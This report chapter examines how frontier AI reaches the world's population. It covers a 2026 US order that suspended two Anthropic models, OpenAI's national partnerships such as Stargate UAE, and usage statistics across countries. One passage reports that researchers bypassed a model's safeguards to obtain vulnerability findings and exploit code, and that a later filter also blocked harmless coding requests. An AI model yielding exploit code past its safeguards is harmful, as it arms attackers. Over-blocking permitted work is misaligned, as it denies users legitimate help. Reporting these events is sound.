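On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners, while Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that the order covered its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone, including Americans.

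The order applied to about 96% of humanity, far more people than any of the published lists exclude. It also excluded people by citizenship rather than by location or ownership. The order itself barred a French engineer in California, who would have lost access even if Anthropic had been able to keep its American users online.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government was alarmed because Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic was defending its own product, but its examples were specific enough for others to check.

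The government lifted its restrictions in stages. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" on 26 June, and that Anthropic restored it to a set of American organizations but not yet to its foreign partners. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement altogether. His letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), also covered "deemed exports", the legal term for giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more coding requests that were harmless.

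Anthropic objected that the order didn't follow a transparent process or rest on technical facts, though it accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases. It later promised the US government early access to important new models, staff to work with its evaluators and computing power for its research. The order also influenced OpenAI. Ghaffary and Eastland report that, at the government's request, OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 Sol to partners the administration had approved. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. If they build such controls, the government could cut off foreigners next time without affecting American voters.

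### Whether exclusion serves humanity or an alliance

A company can benefit people without having them as customers. When it gives a dangerous model only to defenders, the people it refuses also gain if they use the software the defenders fix. Anthropic says that Glasswing's first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Riley reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser, many of which Mozilla has fixed. A Firefox user in Tehran can install those fixes too. If the companies had released the models to everyone at once, attackers might have found the flaws first. Similarly, if an authoritarian government would use AI to watch and punish its own citizens, keeping AI from companies it controls may protect those citizens. OpenAI's Charter forbids helping anyone to harm humanity or unduly concentrate power.

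However, the country lists and the ownership rule apply regardless of whether a user behaves dangerously. They exclude a Cuban doctor and a teacher in Hangzhou because of what their governments might do. Anthropic writes that responsible companies should ensure that transformative technologies serve "US and allied strategic interests", which are the interests of a minority of humanity. Anthropic justifies the ownership rule by saying that authoritarian states can compel companies to act, but within hours of the June order the US government had compelled Anthropic to withdraw a product worldwide. People in Ethiopia or Brazil can't vote for any of these governments. Keeping the most capable AI within one group of states could also create the concentration of power that OpenAI's Charter warns against.

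The first argument supports vetted access much better than it supports the country lists. Mythos posed a specific danger, and Anthropic described the restriction as temporary. The lists keep people in Russia or Cuba from using even a small model to translate a letter. In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models that anyone, including people in China, can download and run. Letting the same people chat with a similarly capable model on OpenAI's own computers, where the company could monitor them, seems to add no danger.

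Companies could help settle the question by publishing how often they catch serious misuse from supported and unsupported places, and whether the attackers they block give up or switch to another model. The little evidence so far weakens the case for broad exclusion. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations, although Anthropic had long refused service to China. State hackers can get around a country ban more easily than ordinary users can. But nobody knows how many attacks the ban prevented, because threat reports don't include attackers who gave up.

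Admissions to the vetted programmes would better show whether danger or alliances guide Anthropic's choices. Its test is whether an attack on an organization could affect more than 100 million people, regardless of alliances. Large banks, telephone networks and software projects in Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria might pass it, and so would several in China. If Anthropic admits those it can lawfully and safely work with, danger probably guides its choices. If it keeps adding smaller organizations in allied countries while larger ones elsewhere wait, alliances would be the better explanation.

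## OpenAI for Countries and other national partnerships

Governments run schools, clinics and public offices, so a deal with a government can bring AI to people who would never subscribe to it. OpenAI makes most of these deals through OpenAI for Countries, which it launched in May 2025. The programme grew out of Stargate, OpenAI's project with Oracle and SoftBank to build AI data centres in the United States. George Osborne, a former British finance minister, took charge of OpenAI for Countries in December 2025.

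### What the programme offers and who pays

When it launched OpenAI for Countries, OpenAI (2025) offered to help governments build domestic data centres, provide citizens with a customized ChatGPT and raise a national fund for start-ups. Partner countries would also invest in Stargate, and so in "continued US-led AI leadership". In January 2026, OpenAI's *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) added education, health, skills training, disaster response and cybersecurity to the offer.

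The Decoder reports that OpenAI and the participating countries jointly fund the programme. The split varies because each deal has its own structure, according to Reuters' *With 'OpenAI for Countries', ChatGPT maker seeks to increase global AI use* (2026).

| Offer | Who pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Local companies and investors build them, and OpenAI pays as a customer | Norway and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) |
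| Local data processing | Terms unpublished | OpenAI's models run on computers inside the UAE |
| Customized ChatGPT | Terms unpublished | A version for the UAE government |
| Education | Prices unpublished | ChatGPT Edu, the version for schools and universities, in Estonia and Kazakhstan |
| Start-up support | OpenAI and local investors, under the original plan | A Greek accelerator that chose 21 of 240 applicants |

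The clearest public terms are for the United States, OpenAI's home country. In September 2026, OpenAI waived a licence fee, normally $15 per user per month, for American public bodies. At that rate, a ministry with 100,000 teachers would pay $18 million a year.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published criteria for choosing countries. Governments can approach the company, and it coordinates infrastructure deals with the US government. By December 2025 it had engaged with more than 50 countries, according to GMX's *Ex-chancellor George Osbourne joins OpenAI*. A month later, Reuters counted 11 that had signed up. That met OpenAI's initial goal of ten projects, which didn't require any of them to be in a poor country.

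A national partnership with OpenAI can commit the parties to very little. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a partnership with Chile to "explore" training for civil servants, new technology for the science ministry and help for start-ups. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups*, notes that the partnership's memorandum isn't binding. It doesn't commit anyone to invest or buy anything, and a joint task force will work out the activities later.

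### Which countries have joined

The table, which may be incomplete, covers 18 countries where OpenAI had announced a partnership by late November 2026. Some of these partnerships are with universities or companies rather than the government. Income groups follow the World Bank's 2025 classification, and populations are rounded.

| Income group | Europe | Middle East and Central Asia | Asia-Pacific | Americas | People |
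|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Estonia, Germany, Greece, Italy, Malta, Norway, Slovakia, UK | UAE | Australia, Singapore, South Korea | Chile, Trinidad and Tobago | 350 million |
| Upper-middle | None | Kazakhstan | None | Argentina | 67 million |
| Lower-middle | None | Jordan | India | None | 1.48 billion |
| Low | None | None | None | None | 0 |

None of the 18 is in Africa. India accounts for more than three-quarters of the people in the table, and about four in five of the rest live in high-income countries. These figures count everyone in a partner country, though most partnerships reach only a small part of the population.

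### The data centre in Abu Dhabi

The UAE was the programme's first partner and has its largest project. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) distinguishes the UAE-US AI Campus, a plan for up to 5 gigawatts (GW) of data centres, from Stargate UAE, its 1 GW first phase. People often confuse the two. At full load, Stargate UAE would use almost three times as much electricity as all the country's data centres do now.

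G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. EnterpriseAM reports that G42 will build the cluster and that OpenAI and Oracle will operate it.

Reports differ on the cost of the UAE data center. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* gives $30 billion for the first gigawatt, while *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026) gives a similar figure for all five gigawatts. Reuters' account is more plausible because a gigawatt of AI computing typically costs tens of billions of dollars, including the chips.

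The project depends on American permission, since Nvidia needs an export licence to sell its best chips to the UAE. Reuters reports that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres in return for access to US technology. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorized G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. At roughly 2 kilowatts each, including the rest of the server, these would draw about 70 megawatts, or 7% of the planned gigawatt. Later licences may have allowed more. The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said the first chips had arrived by May 2026 (Khaleej Times, *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE*, 2026).

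It is less clear who will get to use the computing power. OpenAI will be the first customer. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said in mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025) that every government agency and commercial institution in the country would be able to connect its data to the most advanced models. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* claims that the project could serve a 2,000-mile radius containing up to half the world's population.

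OpenAI's claim that its one-gigawatt Stargate UAE data center in Abu Dhabi could reach up to half the world's population within a 2,000-mile radius looks exaggerated. Roughly 2.4 billion people, or 30% of humanity, live within that distance, including people in Iran and Syria, which OpenAI doesn't serve. Living within range also doesn't give anyone a right to use the computers. One gigawatt shared among 2.4 billion people is about 0.4 watts each, whereas the UAE's 11 million residents would have about 90 watts each if they kept it all. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how much of the capacity, if any, is for poorer countries.

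In February 2026 the builder reported that the structures for the first 200 MW were up and work on the electrical and cooling systems was well under way, according to Zawya's *ALEC says work is progressing on the first 200MW of Stargate*. In June, officials promised 500 MW by the end of the year, according to Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). That figure may include other parts of the campus. In late October The National still expected 200 MW in 2026 but said it was unclear how far the work had progressed.

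Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and in April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate as a possible target. Reuters' sources say the UAE will probably spread Stargate's later phases over several sites, some underground. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned, and OpenAI reported "good progress".

OpenAI has ample commercial reasons to be in Abu Dhabi, which could become its host, customer and shareholder at once. In WAM's *UAE sets global model in harnessing AI for societal progress* (2026), Rod Solaimani, who leads OpenAI's policy work in the region, recalls that talks began in 2023 with the question of whether there would be enough chips and energy. Abu Dhabi also has money to invest. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) describes new agreements with state bodies there at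 a time when regional funds were reportedly discussing joining a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round.

### Did everyone in the UAE get ChatGPT Plus?

In May 2025, news outlets around the world reported that every UAE resident would get ChatGPT Plus for free. *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*, on the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, attributed to OpenAI a similar claim that an enhanced version of ChatGPT would be free nationwide.

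Khaleej Times (2025) traced the story to a sentence in OpenAI's announcement that the UAE would be the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide". The sentence doesn't mention Plus or a price, and people in the UAE could already use ChatGPT. Emirates 24/7's *No Free ChatGPT Plus Subscriptions in the UAE* (2025) then reported that the agreement included no free individual subscriptions. The article mistakenly names a free model that OpenAI had already replaced, but later events support its report about subscriptions. In October 2026 Abu Dhabi launched a public AI course that uses the free version of ChatGPT, according to WAM's *Abu Dhabi launches AiNative training initiative for entire government workforce* (2026). Abu Dhabi would have had little reason to use the free version if residents already had Plus.

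Malta has come closer to what the rumour described. In May 2026 its government agreed with OpenAI to offer a free year of ChatGPT Plus to people who complete an AI literacy course. Malta can afford this because it has fewer than 600,000 people. The same offer would cost Nigeria hundreds of times as much.

### Estonia's schools

Estonia offers better evidence of who a partnership reaches. Its AI Leap Foundation is putting ChatGPT Edu into secondary schools, and OpenAI (2026) reports that the service had reached more than 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers by May 2026. That is about one account for every 56 people in the country.

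OpenAI is working with AI Leap, the University of Tartu and Stanford University to study the effect on learning, and has promised to publish the findings. Its progress report in May included none. The most useful result would be a comparison with similar students who lack access, ideally on tests that both groups take without a chatbot, because an AI tutor can improve students' homework without teaching them anything.

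The other countries' numbers measure activity or opinion:

- **Kazakhstan:** 44,000 active educators sent 1.5 million prompts in the first month, or about 34 each. Nine in ten of those surveyed found ChatGPT Edu useful for work.
- **Slovakia:** More than nine in ten university educators surveyed reported higher productivity, with savings of around five hours a week.
- **Jordan:** More than a million students have "engaged" Siraj, an AI education assistant. OpenAI's report doesn't define engagement, so it could mean anything from daily study to a single question.

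Teachers can judge whether a tool saves them time, though those who like it may be more likely to answer a survey. None of these figures shows that children have learned more. Kazakhstan extended ChatGPT Edu to all 20 of its regions before Estonia's study had reported its results.

### Anthropic in Rwanda

Rwanda, a low-income country of about 14.5 million people, chose to work with Anthropic. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a partnership with Rwanda's government and ALX, an African training company, to bring students a learning assistant built on Claude. A three-year memorandum followed in February 2026. It covers health, education and public administration, including Rwanda's campaigns against malaria and cervical cancer, and gives government software developers access to Claude. The education part included 2,000 Claude Pro subscriptions for teachers.

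At the American price of $20 a month, Rwanda's 2,000 subscriptions are worth $480,000 a year, or about 3 cents per Rwandan. Stargate UAE's first gigawatt will cost about $30 billion, or $2,700 per UAE resident. The comparison is slightly unfair, because investors expect to earn that money back from customers and the Rwandan figure leaves out training and developer credits. Account numbers are easier to compare. Rwanda has one account for every 7,250 people, and Estonia has about 130 times as many per person.

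Even so, a small scheme can do a lot of good if it improves a health ministry's decisions, though nobody could tell whether it had unless Rwanda's government published results. Anthropic also had little to gain commercially from such a poor country. Its purpose of benefiting humanity explains this deal better than most of those described so far, although the deal cost little and brought good publicity.

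Microsoft and Google have national programmes too. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, and the two companies then announced a $1 billion plan for Kenya that included a geothermal-powered data centre. In 2025 Google offered university students in several African countries, including Rwanda, a free year of its AI Pro plan. Students could sign up without waiting for their governments to negotiate, but they had to pay to keep the plan after the first year.

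### Which countries should come first

For a company whose mission covers all of humanity, the best place to begin is wherever a given amount of help would improve the most lives. That is not necessarily in the poorest countries, because a chatbot is of little use to someone with no phone or electricity. Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Bangladesh would be strong candidates. They have about 950 million people between them, many of whom have phones but lack good schools or a doctor nearby. None of the four is among the partners in the table.

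OpenAI began its national partnerships with Estonia in February 2025. The UAE followed in May, Norway and the UK in July, Greece in September, and India in February 2026. Governments that already had money, electricity and capable officials tended to sign first. A company selling a product would expect this pattern, but it would also occur if OpenAI waited for governments to approach it.

OpenAI has two reasonable replies. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a panel that it would work with countries that can't afford huge data centres, saying "It's not just about having capital" (Fortune, 2025). The deals with Jordan and Chile support his claim, since neither required the country to finance a data centre. Solaimani argues that spreading AI widely takes a great deal of computing power and energy, so it makes sense to build first where energy is abundant. A pilot in a small, well-organized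 country like Estonia can also reveal mistakes before they affect millions of children.

Capacity in Abu Dhabi helps someone in Pakistan or Ethiopia only if OpenAI uses it to serve them at a price they can pay, and lessons from Estonia help Bangladesh only if Bangladesh gets a programme. OpenAI could make the promise concrete by reserving a share of Stargate UAE's capacity for low-income countries, or by setting aside places for them in its next group of education partners, which it was still choosing as of May 2026.

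### The claim to spread democratic AI

OpenAI defines democratic AI as AI that protects and incorporates long-standing democratic principles, such as people being free to choose how they work with AI, governments not using it to amass control, and companies competing in a free market. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told Axios that the world would soon have to choose between democratic and autocratic AI (*OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI*, 2025).

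Yet the first partner, the UAE, is a federation of hereditary monarchies that bans political parties. Freedom House, an American organization that rates political rights, classes both the UAE and Kazakhstan as not free. Rwanda has the same rating, so the same question applies to Anthropic's work there, although Anthropic doesn't use the same label for it.

The hardest case is a version of ChatGPT for the UAE government. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that it might restrict some content. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. The public would keep the global version, with restrictions on content prohibited by Emirati law, and OpenAI planned to tell users when a question triggered a restriction. OpenAI updated the programme's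 web page with a link to its localization principles on the day the story appeared.

A notice is much better than silent censorship because users learn that something is missing. Emiratis may also get more honest answers from a lightly restricted ChatGPT than from a chatbot the state built. But OpenAI's own definition requires more. It rules out governments using AI to amass control, and the main partner here is a company run by the national security adviser. Any contractual limits on how his government may use the models are not public.

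The deal also fits poorly with the free-market part of the definition, since the UAE had to give up its AI ties with China to get American chips. Security may justify that condition, but it leaves Emirati buyers with fewer suppliers. According to Fortune, Kwon said OpenAI would provide the engine and countries would do the steering, but voters can replace the government that steers only in a democracy.

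Partner governments describe the benefits differently. Al Otaiba called the UAE's approach a model for bringing AI "to the markets that need it most". The country's AI minister, Omar Al Olama, presented Stargate as evidence of international cooperation and said the UAE was exporting its own models to countries that can't build them. In Estonia, AI Leap's chief operating officer, Laura Kalda, stressed critical thinking and the role of teachers. The US government has its own interest. When critics saw the Gulf investments as a security risk, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, responded that the investments were "hugely beneficial for the United States", Fortune reported. OpenAI's term "democratic" fits Estonia quite well, but "American-led" would be more accurate for the UAE.

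### What happens if a country wants to leave

Al Otaiba has said that the UAE is "all in on American tech" and isn't hedging. This reliance exposes the country to decisions in Washington, such as the June 2026 order that made Anthropic cut off foreigners from its newest models. A data centre on Emirati soil wouldn't prevent a similar cutoff, because OpenAI would still own the models and the US government would still license the chips.

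OpenAI promised in *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) that its models could run on British computers for work where legal jurisdiction matters. Keeping data in the country can satisfy a national privacy law, but a 2018 US law, the CLOUD Act, still lets American investigators demand data that an American company controls abroad.

How much a country could keep if a partnership ended depends on the deal. If OpenAI left Abu Dhabi, G42 could probably keep the buildings and use the chips for other models. The UAE has already developed some of its own, including Jais and K2 Think. A customized ChatGPT would be harder to keep, because the customization is extra training on a model that OpenAI owns.

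Chile has not committed to buying anything, so it can leave the partnership freely. Abu Dhabi's government owns the curriculum of its public AI course and designed it so it could add other suppliers. In Gulf News' *80% of young adults use ChatGPT weekly, OpenAI executive says* (2026), Solaimani also told governments not to think of the choice as one lab or another. But a ministry that has trained tens of thousands of teachers on one product will be reluctant to retrain them, even if the contract allows it.

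In its announcements about the UAE, Estonia and Chile, OpenAI doesn't mention notice periods, limits on price increases or help with moving to another supplier. Those terms matter most to poorer governments. If a discount ended, Estonia could find the money for 25,000 school accounts or switch to a rival, while a low-income country might have to take the tool away from its teachers.

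## Measuring how evenly use is spread across countries

A partnership or a discount doesn't show how many people go on to use AI, or where they live. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft each publish usage data covering more than 100 countries, and the World Bank has analysed web traffic. All four sources show that people in rich countries use AI much more than people in poor ones, but they differ on how much more and on which countries use it most.

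### What each source counts

The Anthropic Economic Index draws on a sample of conversations with Claude. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) gives monthly figures and separates people's own conversations from requests that developers send through the API. The data cover April and May 2026, according to THD's *IA : la Tunisie se classe 48e sur 121 pays*. Anthropic had not updated its public dashboard by mid-November.

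OpenAI's equivalent is called Signals. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026), OpenAI samples one million messages each month from adults on its Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. The sample leaves out Enterprise accounts and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, so it probably undercounts use at work. OpenAI ranks countries by messages per person but doesn't appear to publish the underlying numbers, so readers can see that one country is ahead of another but not by how much.

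Microsoft's measure, AI diffusion, is the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI tool during the period, no matter how much they used it. The estimates start from anonymized activity on Microsoft's platforms, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). Microsoft then adjusts them for internet access, the age of the population and its own share of devices, as ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille* describes.

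Microsoft's data are weakest for many of the poorest countries. Where Microsoft has too little data, it assigns a country the average for its region, so several countries in Sub-Saharan Africa have identical values. Estimates for Russia, Iran and parts of China are also less certain, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026). Microsoft doesn't yet count some newer AI services, and it expects China's figure to rise when it adds them.

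The World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* divides visits to ChatGPT by the number of internet users, using web-traffic estimates from the analytics company Semrush. No United Nations agency appears to publish comparable data on AI use, although the International Telecommunication Union estimates how many people are online.

| Source | Unit | Denominator | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Conversations with Claude | People aged 15 to 64 | Other chatbots; countries with few conversations |
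| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | ChatGPT messages | Population | Children, business accounts and refused countries |
| Microsoft, second quarter of 2026 | People who used a generative AI tool | People aged 15 to 64 | AI inside other software; thin data in Africa |
| World Bank, May 2025 | Visits to ChatGPT | Internet users | People who are offline |

Anyone who uses both Claude and ChatGPT appears in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's data. The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* counts each visitor once across ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but it covers far fewer countries, most of them rich.

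Websites usually infer a visitor's country from the IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, and the companies probably do the same. A VPN replaces that address with its server's, so a programmer in Shanghai who reaches Claude through a server in Singapore would be counted as a user in Singapore. This could inflate the figure for a small country that hosts many VPN servers.

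### The usage index

Anthropic adjusts for population with a simple ratio:

**usage index = country's share of total use ÷ country's share of working-age population**

An index of 1 means that a country uses Claude in proportion to its working-age population. Tunisia accounted for 0.27% of Claude's use in May 2026 and had an index of 1.40, so its share of the working-age population must have been about 0.19%.

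Tunisia has roughly 8 million people of working age, so a share of 0.19% implies a world total of about 4.2 billion. The actual total is about 5.3 billion. Anthropic therefore seems to leave out most of the people in countries where it doesn't offer Claude. If it included them, the index would be about a quarter higher in every country it serves and zero in the countries it doesn't serve.

The index describes one country at a time. To summarize the whole distribution, economists often use the Gini coefficient, which is better known as a measure of income inequality. It is 0 if everyone uses the service equally and approaches 1 if a tiny part of the population does nearly all the using. Suppose the world had three countries:

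| Country | Share of population | Share of use | Usage index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% | 0.33 |
| B | 30% | 30% | 1 |
| C | 10% | 50% | 5 |

The average person in C uses the service 15 times as much as the average person in A. To calculate the Gini coefficient, put the countries in order from the lowest index to the highest and add up their shares. The first 60% of people account for 20% of use, the first 90% for 50%, and everyone together for 100%. A line through these points is called a Lorenz curve. The area under each stretch of it is the width multiplied by the average height:

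- **A:** 0.6 × (0 + 0.2) ÷ 2 = 0.060
- **B:** 0.3 × (0.2 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.105
- **C:** 0.1 × (0.5 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.075

The total area is 0.24. Equal use would give a straight diagonal line with an area of 0.5 beneath it. The Gini coefficient is 1 minus twice the area, or 1 − 0.48 = 0.52.

A company could make use look more evenly spread by leaving countries out of the calculation. Suppose A, B and C together hold 79% of humanity, and the company refuses to serve the other 21%, about the share that OpenAI refuses to serve. Counting those people as non-users raises the Gini coefficient from 0.52 to 0.62.

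The Gini coefficient can also fall when nobody in a poor country gains anything. If people in C used the service half as much and nothing else changed, the coefficient would drop to 0.39, and A's index would rise from 0.33 to 0.44. A company that wants to show progress should therefore also publish use per person.

Both measures average use across a whole country, so they hide differences within it. A farmer in Bihar and a programmer in Bengaluru, for example, have the same index. Yet four Indian states and territories (Maharashtra, Tamil Nadu, Karnataka and Delhi) account for over half of the country's Claude use, according to The Indian Express' *India is the No. 2 market for Claude* (2026).

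### Which countries use AI most and least

In the second quarter of 2026, 18.8% of the world's working-age population used generative AI, according to Microsoft figures reported in Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026). The UAE led with 73.3%, followed by Singapore with 64.3%. The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, was 21st with about 33%.

Australia had the highest Claude usage index in the June edition, at 6.40. Singapore, Switzerland, Luxembourg and New Zealand followed with indices between 4.8 and 5.9, according to El Observador's *Uruguay lidera América Latina en uso per cápita de Claude*. The UAE wasn't in the top five.

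It is harder to say which country uses AI least. Haiti's index of 0.14 was the lowest in Latin America, about one forty-sixth of Australia's. But Anthropic's ranking covers only 121 countries and probably leaves out those with the least use. The lowest values in Microsoft's data could belong to countries for which Microsoft has only a regional average.

The rankings also conflict. In the table below, the Microsoft figures come from Blu Radio's *Colombia se consolida como el país líder de Sudamérica* and the ChatGPT ranks from El Observador's *Uruguay es el país de América Latina que más usa ChatGPT*.

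| Country | Working-age people using AI (Microsoft) | Claude usage index (Anthropic) | ChatGPT rank out of 173 (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costa Rica | 29.7% | 1.57 | 56 |
| Colombia | 25.9% | 1.18 | Below 43 |
| Dominican Republic | 25.8% | 0.67 | Below 43 |
| Mexico | 21.4% | 0.63 | Below 43 |
| Brazil | 20.2% | 0.96 | 71 |
| Uruguay | Below 25.9% | 1.89 | 43 |

Colombia has the highest share of people who use AI in South America, but Uruguay leads Latin America in use of both Claude and ChatGPT per person. Both results can be right if a larger share of Colombians have tried AI but Uruguayan users send more messages. The popularity of particular products also matters. Colombia and the Dominican Republic have almost the same share of AI users, yet Colombians use Claude nearly twice as much per person. Ranks can also change a lot without an obvious cause. Uruguay rose from 69th to 35th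 for ChatGPT in the first half of 2025, then fell to 54th by the end of the year.

Sources disagree much more about the world total. Exame's *IA generativa chega a 53% da população mundial em três anos* (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, says generative AI has reached about 53% of the world's population, nearly three times Microsoft's figure. The same article ranks the United States 24th, at 28.3%. A world average of 53% makes no sense if the 24th-ranked country is at 28%, so the two figures must come from different measures. Surveys of American adults have found rates in the mid-50s percent, so the 53% may describe the United States rather than the world.

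### Income and the size of the gap

The World Bank's *From predictions to practice* reports that Claude's usage index averages 2.02 in high-income countries and below 1 in every other income group it compares. It leaves out low-income countries because it has too few observations for them. Anthropic (2026) found in January that income per person explains much of the variation in use between countries.

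India ranks second in the world in total use of Claude but 101st of 116 countries in use per working-age person. Anthropic says the per-person figure is about what India's income would predict. Use in some other countries does not match their income as closely. Tunisia's use per working-age person is more than twice Mexico's, although Mexicans earn roughly three times as much on average.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the measure. In May 2025, internet users in high-income countries visited ChatGPT nearly 50 times as often as those in low-income countries, 8 times as often as those in lower-middle-income countries and 3 times as often as those in upper-middle-income countries. About a quarter of people in low-income countries are online, compared with more than nine in ten in high-income countries, so counting visits per person rather than per internet user would raise the largest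 gap from nearly 50 times to nearly 200.

Microsoft finds a much smaller gap because it counts everyone who uses AI, however little, and compares only two large groups. The table shows its figures for the Global North and the Global South, roughly the richer and poorer countries. The first-quarter figures follow from the increases Blu Radio reports. Microsoft published the North's figure of 24.7% for late 2025, and the South's figure for that period is consistent with the world average of 16.3%.

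| Period | North | South | Gap in percentage points | North ÷ South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap between the North and the South has widened in percentage points, but the ratio has hardly changed. At its latest growth rate of 0.8 points a quarter, the South would take about four years to reach the North's current level.

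OpenAI's figures are more encouraging. *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that weekly users have grown fastest, relative to July 2023, in countries with lower scores on the Human Development Index, a UN measure that combines income, education and life expectancy. An earlier OpenAI study found that adoption had risen more than four times faster in low- and middle-income countries than in wealthier ones, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI study shows ChatGPT adoption widening*.

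Use can grow faster in poorer countries even as the gap that Microsoft reports widens. If use rises from 1% to 5% of people in a poor country and from 20% to 40% in a rich one, it grows much faster in the poor country, but the gap widens from 19 to 35 percentage points. Faster relative growth would eventually close the gap if it lasted. In the latest quarter of Microsoft's data, relative growth was about 5% in both groups.

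Total traffic can mislead in a similar way. Middle-income countries produced more than 40% of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025, according to the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025). But about three-quarters of the world's people live in those countries, so their usage index would be only a little over 0.5. Their share of traffic was about half in March 2024, according to eTrade for all's *Who on earth is using generative AI?*, so it may have fallen.

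### Why use is not benefit

Access means that someone could use an AI service, which requires a connection, a device, a price they can pay and a language the model handles well. Use means that they do, and benefit means that the service leaves them better off than they would have been without it. Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to take part in the AI economy. Usage data provide little evidence of whether people who do have access benefit from it.

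People in different countries use AI for different things. In Microsoft's Copilot, questions about schoolwork are 32% more common in the Global South than the world average, and shopping research is 17% more common in the North. In May 2026, coursework made up 52% of Tunisia's conversations with Claude, against 16% worldwide, and work made up 28%, against 43% worldwide. Tunisia's index counts each conversation equally, whatever its benefit. Explaining algebra to a Tunisian student who has no tutor could bring a larger benefit than anything Claude does for a Swiss consultant, but if Claude writes the student's essay, the student may learn less than before.

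A message can also come from a small or a large model. OpenAI's *Ending the capability overhang* compares more than 70 countries by "thinking capabilities", its term for the number of tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. The leading countries use three times as many of these tokens per person as the lagging ones. Paid subscriptions may explain part of the difference.

Early users may also get further ahead as they gain experience. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that people get better results the longer they have used Claude, and suggests that this could widen existing inequalities. But the people who kept using Claude may simply be those it suited from the start. *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026) makes a related objection to a Financial Times headline, which said Anthropic had warned that rich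 countries' greater use of AI risks deepening inequality. It argues that Anthropic's January report doesn't really support the claim. The report measured who uses Claude and how they use it, but not incomes.

Anthropic (2026) also asked Claude questions about anonymized transcripts to estimate how often Claude succeeds at a task. From these, Claude can judge whether a piece of code looks finished, but not whether the user's business made more money.

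Microsoft cautions that adoption doesn't show how much a country gains from AI, according to Világgazdaság's *Van valami, amiben Magyarország maga mögé utasította az egész régiót* (2026). The company surveyed 20,000 workers who use AI in ten countries, and the effect they perceived from AI was more than twice as strongly associated with their organization, including its culture and managers, as with their own attitudes and behaviour. A country with many users but poorly run firms could therefore gain little.

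Even large productivity gains from AI may not reach the people who use it. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and three colleagues model the US economy in 2030 for Anthropic. When AI fully automates a task in their model, the wages for that task go to the owners of capital. In the most extreme scenario, output is 32.4% higher than it would be without AI, but wages in office and professional work are 11.5% lower, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Misuse Dossier And 2030 Economic Model* (2026). Workers' share of national income falls from 60% to 45.2%.

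The model covers only the United States, where the government could at least tax the people who gain. A country that sells office work to foreign clients, as India does, could lose wages while the profits go to shareholders abroad, whom its government can't easily tax. Its people might still gain as consumers, through cheaper services or better medical advice. The country could have a high usage index in either case.

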